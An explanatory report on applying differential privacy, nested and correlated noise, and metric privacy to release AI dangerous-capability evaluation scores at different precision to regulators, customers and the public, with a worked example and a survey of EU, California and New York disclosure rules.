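# Sharing Dangerous-Capability Test Results at Different Precision with Regulators, Customers and the Public: Does Nested Noise Stop Recipients from Gaining by Collusion?

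## Background: dangerous-capability tests and differential privacy

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as helping with a biological or cyber attack. Developers run these tests before they release a model, sometimes with outside evaluators, and use the results to decide how strict its safeguards should be. Regulators, business customers and the public all want the results, but a regulator may need an accurate score, while the others can manage with a rough one.

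Differential privacy is a mathematical framework for publishing statistics without exposing any single item in the data behind them. It adds random noise to the statistics. More noise makes a figure less precise, so a developer could use it to give each audience a different level of precision. If the developer designs the noise badly, however, audiences can share their rough figures and average them to recover an accurate one.

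### What an evaluation produces

The simplest result is a score on tasks that a computer can mark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report released with the model, reports several such scores. On two long virology exercises, which test whether a model can plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would slip past DNA-synthesis companies' screening. It met all five marking criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires meeting them for all ten.

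The decimals somewhat overstate the precision of these scores. Anthropic had recently updated the image-question test, and the update lowered the score of one older model, Claude Opus 5, from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised that of another, Claude Mythos 5, from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider differences of that size meaningful.

Other evaluations measure what people can do with the model's help. In an uplift trial, researchers compare participants who use the model with participants who have an older model or none. Anthropic ran two such trials in biology for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that model's system card, reports that participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with its predecessor. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also held a 16-hour exercise in which biologists, paired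 with specialists in language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

Anthropic also asks expert reviewers to rate a model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists put it level with a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on the scale, and a third gave it 0, which lowers the chemists' average from 3 to 2.

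Developers gather all this to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce such weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the few specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and applies real-time filters, access controls and protection against theft of the model's weights.

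OpenAI has a comparable "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out such capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, based on test results and expert assessments. By the model's release in September 2026, OpenAI had reached a firmer judgement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold and that the company strengthened its protections in response.

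These thresholds are written in words, and no single score settles whether a model meets them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have triggered CB-2. Comparing a pass rate with a numerical threshold therefore simplifies how developers decide. This simplified case also suits differential privacy best, because one task can change a pass rate by at most a known amount, whereas Gaussian noise cannot be added to written expert judgement.

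### Why precise figures are sensitive, and what withholding costs

Detailed test results can help an attacker. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warned that full evaluation transcripts might reveal information about specific pathogens or weak points in a model's safeguards. A bare score reveals far less, but it may still show an attacker which model is worth trying to misuse, and a breakdown by step would show where the model still needs a human expert.

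Exact scores can also expose a private test set. Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 124 of 200 tasks, then drops one task and reports 123 of 199. The two scores show that the model had solved the dropped task, so a reader who knows what that task was learns one specific thing the model can do.

Disclosure may also help rivals. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that confidential details might help other developers to speed up. Governments may want results withheld too. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026),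 Hsiao relayed a report from unnamed sources that the US administration had told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities.

The Anthropic case also shows what readers lose when a public result is imprecise. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. Anthropic cites the absence of a sustained twofold acceleration as one reason for placing its models below a risk threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative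 than "less than two." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording did not show how close the estimate was to two. A rough number with a stated margin of error would have shown this without revealing the evidence behind it.

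Proposals for disclosure mostly concern how much text outsiders see. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) set out four options for disclosing assessments that evaluators carry out inside a company: no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They favour detailed reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact. Varying the precision of a number would be a different tool, and no developer appears to have used differential privacy to do it. A renewed search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no published use of differential privacy for capability results, though it would miss a scheme that a company describes only on its website or keeps private. The case for the idea therefore has to rest on theory, comparable systems for other kinds of data, and how developers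 disclose results now.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer's model solves 124 of 200 private tasks, a score of 62%. The developer has decided to strengthen its safeguards if the score reaches 65%. It divides recipients into three tiers (the regulator, the customers and the public) and gives everyone in a tier the result at the same precision.

The developer adds random noise to the 62% for each tier, so nobody outside the company receives the exact score. The noise comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Its standard deviation, or typical size, is 1 percentage point for the regulator, 3 for customers and 6 for the public. The true score is 3 points below the threshold, which is three standard deviations of the regulator's noise but only half a standard deviation of the public's. The regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the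 model is under the threshold, but the public cannot. These numbers and the calculations based on them are illustrative.

### Differential privacy

Imagine two versions of the developer's results, identical except that the model solved a certain task in one and failed it in the other. Someone who sees only the published figure should find it hard to tell which version lies behind it. Differential privacy states this as an inequality. In the formulation of Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2018), in *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy*, with slightly different symbols, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if

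Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0 both versions give every output with the same probability, and the published figure is useless. At ε = 0.1 no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely under one version as under the other, and at ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4. A larger ε means a more accurate figure and less privacy.

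**Adjacency** is the rule, chosen by the developer, for which two versions of the test results an observer should find hard to tell apart. The example uses the rule that *A glossary of differential privacy terms* lists as replace-one. Both versions contain the same 200 tasks and differ in the outcome of one task, so a result of 124 solved is adjacent to 123 and to 125. This rule does not protect the number of tasks, so the developer can state that number exactly. A developer that wants to hide the score itself, rather than the outcome of one task, needs a wider rule.

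**Sensitivity** is the most that a statistic can change between adjacent versions. Each of the 200 tasks is worth 0.5 percentage points, so the sensitivity of the score is 0.5 points. The term does not refer to how delicate the data are.

The **Laplace mechanism** adds noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall exponentially. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, so a sensitivity of 0.5 points and ε = 0.5 give a scale of 1 point and a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. This satisfies the inequality because changing one task's outcome shifts the whole curve by half a point. Since the curve falls exponentially, the shift changes its height at any given output by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is the limit for ε = 0.5.

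The **Gaussian mechanism** adds bell-curve noise, as in the example. It cannot satisfy the inequality for any finite ε, because far out in the tails the ratio between the two shifted curves grows without limit, even though outputs there are extremely rare. Theorists therefore use a variant, zero-concentrated differential privacy, which bounds the ratio in an averaged sense and measures privacy loss by a number ρ (rho). For a statistic with sensitivity Δ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

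ρ = Δ² / (2σ²).

The logarithm of the ratio between the two curves at the published figure measures how strongly that figure favours the true version over its neighbour. With Gaussian noise, this logarithm follows a bell curve with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and a variance of twice that. The mean is ρ, so ρ is the average strength of the evidence that one release provides. For the regulator, ρ is 0.5² / (2 × 1²) = 0.125, and halving σ would quadruple it.

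| Tier | Standard deviation of noise | Range of about 95% of possible figures | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1 point | 60% to 64% | 0.125 |
| Customers | 3 points | 56% to 68% | 0.0139 |
| Public | 6 points | 50% to 74% | 0.0035 |

**Post-processing** is any further computation on a released output that does not use the protected data again, and it cannot increase the privacy loss. A customer who receives 58.7% can round it to 59%, or calculate that it is 6.3 points below the threshold, and ρ stays at 0.0139. Nested noise depends on this rule. If the developer makes the public's figure by adding more noise to the customers' figure, without going back to the 124 solved tasks, releasing both figures causes no more privacy loss than releasing the customers' figure alone.

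Each new release computed from the data adds to the privacy loss, and **composition** rules bound the total. Two Laplace releases with ε = 0.5 each have a combined loss of at most 1. Values of ρ add up in the same way. Suppose the developer draws independent noise for every customer, and nine customers pool their figures. Their combined ρ is 9 × 0.0139, or 0.125, the same as the regulator's. Averaging the nine figures reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 3 points to 1. With a tenth customer, the group would have a more precise estimate than the regulator.

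Koufogiannis and colleagues stress, however, that the sum is an upper bound and can greatly overstate the loss. The sum of the ρ values is exact for separate Gaussian draws, but the true loss can be much smaller when one figure's noise depends on another's.

### The question about coalitions

A coalition is any group of recipients who pool the figures they received, and its best tier is the most accurate tier that any member belongs to. If the developer adds separate noise to each tier's figure, the coalition's pooled figures have a larger privacy loss than the best-tier figure alone. In the example, a regulator, some customers and a few members of the public could combine their numbers and estimate the 62% more closely than the regulator could alone. Koufogiannis and colleagues proved that, for Laplace noise, a developer can avoid this by correlating the noise across releases. The joint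 privacy loss of the whole series then equals the largest ε of any single release, and each figure is as accurate as it would have been on its own.

The least private figure is the most accurate one and has the largest single privacy loss. When the regulator and a journalist who holds the public figure pool what they have, the bound on the pair's privacy loss is the regulator's 0.125, and the journalist's 0.0035 does not reduce it. The word "private" is ambiguous because researchers apply it to the protected data, the noisy output and the mechanism, and the glossary suggests avoiding it.

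Correlated noise can stop a coalition from learning more than its best-informed member already knew, but it can't stop that member from sharing its result with the others, who then gain. The journalist, for example, started with a result that had noise of 6 points and, after talking to the regulator, has one with noise of 1.

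## Deciding who receives which results

Before choosing what noise to add, a developer has to decide who gets which results. Developers already give regulators, outside reviewers and the public different versions of their reports, but by including or removing passages. The law settles some of these choices. In the European Union, it leaves developers little room to give the regulator anything but an exact figure.

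### Tiers for biology evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sets out three levels of disclosure for biology tests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

| Level | Who may see the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, models tested, accuracy on benchmarks, overall risk level, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
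| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Exploitable weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

These levels separate information by kind. The guidance never suggests giving one reader a score to the nearest point and another the same score to the nearest ten. It recommends that public reports include a model's benchmark accuracy and summarise findings from both public and private test sets. The developer in the invented example would therefore publish its 62% without noise and keep the 200 tasks to itself. Adding 6 points of noise would give the public less information than the Forum recommends.

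Noise looks more useful where the Forum allows exceptions. The Forum marks several kinds of information, including the key findings, as dependent on the result. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, developers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like an overall risk level. Readers would learn more from a noisy score than from the word "high". Adding noise would also let the developer follow one rule for every result. If it withheld only alarming scores, readers could infer that a missing score was alarming.

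Business customers have no clear place in the Forum's scheme. Its trusted networks include "key vendors," and a company that deploys a model may learn of a specific weakness if it affects the company's decisions. Neither provision covers an ordinary customer who wants to compare two models before buying one. A developer that wanted a customer tier would have to create it itself, and the tier's terms would depend on contracts.

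### What the European Union requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. A code of practice describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with it. The code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety duties of developers that sign the code.

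Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put the model on the market. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the model's "systemic risks," the Act's term for large-scale harms, and explains how the developer ran and scored the tests. The developer may redact the AI Office's copy only where national-security law requires it. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim report at once.

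A score with 1 point of noise would not meet these terms. "All results" most naturally includes the 124 tasks solved out of 200, and the code gives no general permission to make them less precise. Noise would also not hide much from the AI Office. Signatories must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply a sufficiently large number of further samples if the AI Office asks. With enough samples, officials could mark the answers themselves and estimate the score without the developer's noise.

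The Act still applies to developers that do not sign the code. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 91* obliges a developer to supply the information the Commission requests. Under *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. If the Commission asked for a score and received a noisy one, it could reasonably call the answer incomplete, even if the developer had described the noise.

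The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary must still describe the results at a high level. The code allows removals but does not mention altering numbers. A noisy score would probably satisfy the code if the developer clearly labelled the noise, since a "high-level description" need not contain a score.

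### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act became law that December, and the governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

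Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The laws don't specify how precise the summaries must be.

Neither state's release rules require developers to give a regulator a fuller report than they publish. California's Office of Emergency Services and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services receive confidential summaries, usually every three months, but these cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The laws therefore do not rule out noise even in what a state agency receives. New York's office could change this, because it may consider additional reporting requirements.

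New York's office may also pass its summaries to other government bodies. A developer should therefore assume that official recipients will lawfully pool their results, and should treat them as a coalition from the start. Both laws exempt the internal-use summaries from public-records requests, which makes it harder for a journalist to obtain them and combine them with other results.

For published documents, both laws allow redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If noise counts as a redaction, a developer can meet these conditions without weakening the privacy guarantee. Differential privacy holds even when the noise distribution is public, as long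 as the particular draw stays secret, so the developer can announce that it added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6 points.

The two laws also prohibit a developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Unlabelled noise would be hard to defend under this rule. If the model had really scored 68%, 3 points above the threshold, 6 points of noise would put the public figure below 65% about 31% of the time. In those cases, the developer would publish a reassuring number while knowing that the true one was worse.

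A label largely solves this problem. If the noisy figure came out at 58%, the developer could publish it with the standard deviation and a 95% range of roughly 46% to 70%. Readers would see that the 65% threshold lay inside the range, so the figure did not settle whether the model was below it. The developer still could not claim that the model was safely below 65%. Neither law mentions deliberate noise, so a developer would rely on its own interpretation. New York's penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

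### What developers and governments do now

Anthropic, for example, gives different audiences different versions of its risk reports. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees receive the complete report, and other staff with ordinary clearance receive a minimally redacted one. Anthropic may omit material from the public version for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. Outside reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold by law or to preserve its legal rights. They may publish criticism as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

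The first report under this system came out in February 2026. In the public version, Anthropic lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted." METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a fuller version of the report, which included five passages that the public could not read. METR also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) announced the review in May, after updating its assessment to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

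Anthropic's policy treats a report as "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. This is a useful test for any published number with noise added. When such a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, the company must obtain an outside review. The public score in the invented example is too noisy for readers to make that judgment, but an outside reviewer with the exact score could tell them whether the developer had applied its threshold correctly. That answer would reveal something about the score, so the developer would have to count it as a further release.

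Redaction can also remove more than it needs to. Anthropic had its model Claude write a review for its August 2026 report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review criticised the company for withholding an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. Adding noise works on numbers, so it could not have produced an abstracted account of an incident, but the criticism still supports offering readers something between full detail and nothing.

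Government institutes, unlike other recipients, can test models themselves. An institute with access to a model can run its own tasks and get a score without the developer's noise. It would then learn roughly how capable the model was, and the developer's noise would protect only the results on the developer's private tasks.

That access is often voluntary. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. By December the institute was again publishing results on both companies' models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a pre-release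 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

Outsiders know less about arrangements in the United States. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents. The public therefore has no official account of which results American agencies receive under the framework or how detailed they are.

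### How much should developers disclose?

The strongest reason for disclosing more is that outsiders cannot check a safety claim without the evidence behind it. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued that companies should report how a model performs before and after they add safeguards. Either result can mislead on its own, because a low score after mitigation may hide a dangerous capability that would return if someone bypassed the safeguards, and a high score before mitigation is weak evidence about the product people can use. They also found that companies' published results were often too vague to inform policy, and they wanted developers to be required to give both sets of results to approved government bodies.

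Noisy figures can still serve that purpose. Suppose that safeguards reduce the example's score from 62% to 10%, and the developer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 6 points to each public figure. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Readers would usually see a drop of between 35 and 69 points, enough to show that the safeguards had a large effect. They would learn much less if the true drop were 5 points. Publishing the second figure would also add to the privacy loss.

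The Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They argue that publishing the evidence should be less hazardous if the claim is true, and that outsiders have more reason to examine it because the developer is using it to justify releasing the model. The hypothetical developer is in roughly this position, since it relies on its 62% result to show that it does not yet need stronger safeguards. The argument therefore counts against adding noise to results just below a threshold, where the developer might like to add it.

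The Forum also identifies two risks of disclosure. An information hazard arises when the content of a report helps someone cause harm, and an attention hazard arises when the report alerts people to a way of causing harm that they might not have considered. The Forum recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that this will create neither hazard. It also allows a developer to share details of a weakness more widely once the problem is fixed, or after a set period such as 12 months.

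Adding noise to a score cannot make it safe to publish dangerous details, such as the name of a virus or a complete threat model. The developer can usually remove those details without changing the score. Publishing the exact score carries smaller risks, which justify adding noise only when they outweigh the public's interest in checking the developer's claim. For many benchmarks, these risks probably don't outweigh that interest, and the developer should publish the exact score.

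### Which recipients could accept noise

Where a developer does have good reason to blur a score, current law and practice suggest the following division.

| Recipient | Figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Exact | The code requires all relevant results, with almost no redaction |
| Outside reviewers | Exact | They need the evidence to check the developer's conclusion |
| Government bodies without a right to the score | 1 point of noise | They receive results voluntarily or in summary |
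| Customers | 3 points of noise | A contract can set the precision and forbid sharing |
| Public | 6 points of noise | The rules ask for summaries, but the developer must label the noise |

The regulator in the invented example belongs in the third row. It could be a state agency, or a foreign institute that would otherwise receive nothing. A government body that decides whether a model may be released should get the exact score even where no law requires it, because a 1-point error could change the decision when a result is close to the threshold.

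The customer tier is the least secure. A developer with thousands of customers should expect at least one to leak the customer figure, even if the contract forbids it, and the public would then have a score with 3 points of noise. If that would be unacceptable, the developer should restrict the tier to a few customers who need the more precise figure, or give every customer the public one.

The AI Office and outside reviewers are at the top of the chain and receive the exact result, while recipients below them receive noisy figures. Any coalition that includes the AI Office or a reviewer can therefore obtain the true 62%, whatever noise the developer adds. The developer has to rely on confidentiality rules, which bind both the AI Office and the reviewers, to guard against this. Correlated noise can still limit what the other recipients learn by pooling their figures, for example when a state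 agency shares figures with several customers, or a customer with a journalist.

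## Deciding what the noise must hide

Once a developer knows who will receive noisy figures, it has to decide what the noise should hide from them. Differential privacy limits only how well a recipient can tell two adjacent versions of the data apart. The developer could protect the outcome of one task, one person who took part in a human trial, or the score itself. Noise that protects one of these well may barely protect another.

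Specialists call this choice the unit of privacy. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if their units differ. Readers therefore learn very little when a developer announces "ε = 1" without naming the unit.

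### One task's outcome

The invented example has used this unit so far. One task moves the score by 0.5 percentage points, so Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a scale of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of about 0.7. This noise does not hide the headline score, because the published figure will land within 1.5 points of the true 62% about 95% of the time and will exceed the 65% threshold only about once in 800 releases.

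The outcome of a single task is much better hidden. If an attacker knows the other 199 outcomes and thinks it equally likely that the model solved or failed the last task, an exact score would reveal which happened. The noisy score can raise the attacker's confidence from 50% to at most 73%. The noise also makes it harder to learn a task's outcome by comparing scores from before and after the developer drops that task, because only the first score depends on the outcome.

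Readers can still draw conclusions about a task from the overall score. In *Attribute Privacy*, Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) note that if a differentially private study links smoking to lung disease, people can infer that a known smoker in the dataset is at higher risk. Similarly, if a model had solved 196 of 200 tasks, a reader could be about 98% sure that it had solved any particular one, and this would not violate the differential privacy guarantee.

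Related tasks are a harder problem. Suppose ten of the 200 tasks test one laboratory technique, and a model tends to solve all ten or none, which moves the score by 5 points. At ε = 1 per task, the guarantee allows the probability of a given published score to differ between the two cases by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. To hide whether the model has mastered the technique, the developer must treat the ten tasks as one unit, which raises the standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 to about 7 points.

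The unit can also be too small. NIST's glossary entry for *event-level privacy* defines neighbouring databases as those that differ in one event, such as a single transaction. If the model attempts every task ten times and the score averages the attempts, one attempt moves the score by only 0.05 points. Noise of that size would hide the result of one attempt but not the model's overall result on the task.

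Task-level protection also hides whether the model can do a specific dangerous step, which a regulator may want to know. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes the same conflict in research that measures how much each training example contributed to a model. Such research tries to detect the effect of single records, which differential privacy suppresses. The paper distinguishes publishing all the scores from telling each record's owner only that record's score. A developer could likewise tell each outside expert who wrote a test task how the model did on that task, while protecting the rest.

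### One person in a human trial

Human trials are closer to what differential privacy was invented for. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a non-pathogenic virus. Seventy-seven participants could use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the first group and five in the second completed the three core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models date from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

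Here two datasets are adjacent if they differ in everything recorded about one participant. One person's result moves a group's completion rate by about 1.3 points. Laplace noise at ε = 1 on the difference between the groups would therefore have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, larger than the observed difference of 1.4. That sounds ruinous but isn't. With so few successes, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of about 3.8 points, and the noise would raise the total to about 4.2. (This is an illustration. Hong and colleagues published exact counts.)

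Participants are most exposed when counts are small. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, which the rules prohibited. Anyone who knew 75 of the 76 answers could work out the last one from the exact count.

Participant-level protection has to cover everything a person contributed. Hong and colleagues recorded attendance, surveys, laboratory notebooks, web use and chats, and allowed unlimited attempts at each task. Noise sized to hide one chat or one submitted sample would not hide the person, and each further statistic released adds to that person's privacy loss. One person can also change some statistics substantially. Use of the language models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), so replacing the heaviest user with the lightest would change the average for the 77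 by about 18,000 tokens. Because the noise must be scaled to the largest value that could occur, the researchers would have to cap each person's usage before adding it.

Instead of noise, the trial relied on informed consent, ethics approval, and secret participant codes and pseudonyms, which also helped to keep the assessors blind. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Adding noise to the small counts could have supplemented these safeguards with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss would be much greater in a smaller exercise. In Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, which had nine participants, one person's answer changes the result by 11 percentage points, and noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 16 points.

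### Why ordinary differential privacy leaves the score visible

Even with participant-level noise, readers of the novice trial would see that few people in either group finished. Zhang and colleagues write that differential privacy "does not aim to protect population-level information". Researchers designed it to let analysts learn a dataset's overall properties without sacrificing anyone's privacy.

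The noise only has to hide the effect of one record, and that effect shrinks as the dataset grows. If the developer expanded its test from 200 tasks to 2,000, the noise needed at ε = 1 would fall from 0.7 points to 0.07. A larger and better test would therefore reveal the score more precisely under the same guarantee.

Adding noise to each record separately doesn't help much either. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, tried to publish page-view data for 117,277 Wikipedia pages while hiding the average. Noise centred on zero leaves the expected average unchanged, and with independent errors on that many pages, the typical error in the average is about 340 times smaller than the error on a single page. A developer that published noisy results for every task would face the same problem on a smaller scale. To hide the score, it has to add noise to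 the score itself and choose the amount for that purpose.

The crudest definition of adjacency counts any two scores as adjacent. The sensitivity is then 100 points, and Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 141 points, which makes the reported score useless.

### Hiding the score by distance

Metric privacy offers a compromise: nearby scores should be hard to tell apart, and distant ones may be easier. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy*, note that it is also called Lipschitz privacy. Applied to a score, it requires that

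Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε|x − x′|) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for every pair of possible scores x and x′ and every set S of outputs. Two scores d points apart are therefore distinguishable by a factor of at most e^(εd), and ε is now a privacy loss per percentage point. At ε = 0.2, the factor is 1.8 for scores of 62% and 65%, and about 400 for scores of 62% and 32%. The recipient learns roughly how capable the model is but has only weak evidence about which side of the threshold it falls on.

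Laplace noise satisfies this rule for the same reason that it satisfies the ordinary one, except that the distance between the two scores replaces the half-point shift. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (Hu, Nguyen and Rahimian, 2026) describes a mechanism whose error in one dimension has an average size of 1/ε, or 5 points at ε = 0.2.

The idea is best known for its use with location data. A phone user may be willing to reveal the city but not the street, so *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) ties the protection to the straight-line distance between two places. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) explains that ordinary differential privacy is a special case in which distance is the number of records that differ. Scores of 62% and 65% are six tasks apart, so ε = 1 per task allows a factor of e^6 between them, again about 400. Protecting the score takes the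 same kind of noise as protecting a single task, but much more of it.

The example's Gaussian noise does not meet the metric rule either, but the formula for ρ still works if d, the distance between two scores, replaces the sensitivity, giving ρ = d²/(2σ²). The table shows how often a recipient would correctly guess which of two equally likely possibilities is true, compared with 50% for a blind guess. For the single task, we assume the recipient knows every other outcome.

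| Tier | Standard deviation of noise | Did the model solve one given task? | Is the score 62% or 65%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1 point | 60% | 93% |
| Customers | 3 points | 53% | 69% |
| Public | 6 points | 52% | 60% |

The public's noise protects a 3-point difference in the score exactly as well as the regulator's noise protects one task. The regulator's noise barely hides the score, as the developer intended.

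Metric privacy also suits a tiered release. It keeps the rules for post-processing and composition, and Koufogiannis and colleagues stated their gradual-release theorem for it, under the name Lipschitz privacy. Their proof needs noise that is exactly optimal. Laplace noise is optimal under Lipschitz privacy, but a staircase-shaped distribution does better under the ordinary definition. They also show that the ordinary guarantee follows from the Lipschitz one. A loss of 0.2 per point implies a loss of 0.1 per task, so a developer that protects the score this way also limits what that figure reveals about each task's outcome.

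The developer still has to choose how to measure distance, a difficulty that Lin and colleagues raise. A rise from 0% to 3% is the same distance in percentage points as a rise from 62% to 65%, but on a test of weapons-related tasks, the first successes may matter much more.

### Hiding a property of a whole dataset

Metric privacy covers a figure computed from the score, but a developer may also publish other statistics that reveal the score. Suppose successful attempts usually take fewer steps. If the developer reports the average number of steps the model took per task, readers could use it to estimate the pass rate.

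Attribute privacy addresses this case. The data owner lists the facts it wants to keep secret, the pairs of facts that observers should not be able to tell apart, and the distributions that might have produced the data. A pair might be "the pass rate is below 65%" and "the pass rate is 65% or more". The published statistic must look similar whichever fact is true. The amount of noise needed depends on how strongly the secret affects that statistic.

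Zhang and colleagues distinguish a property of the dataset from a property of the population it comes from. In the example, the dataset property is the 62% score on these 200 tasks, and the population property is the model's underlying success rate on tasks of this kind. Someone planning to misuse the model cares about the underlying rate, and even the exact score estimates it with a standard error of about 3.4 points, if the tasks are a random sample.

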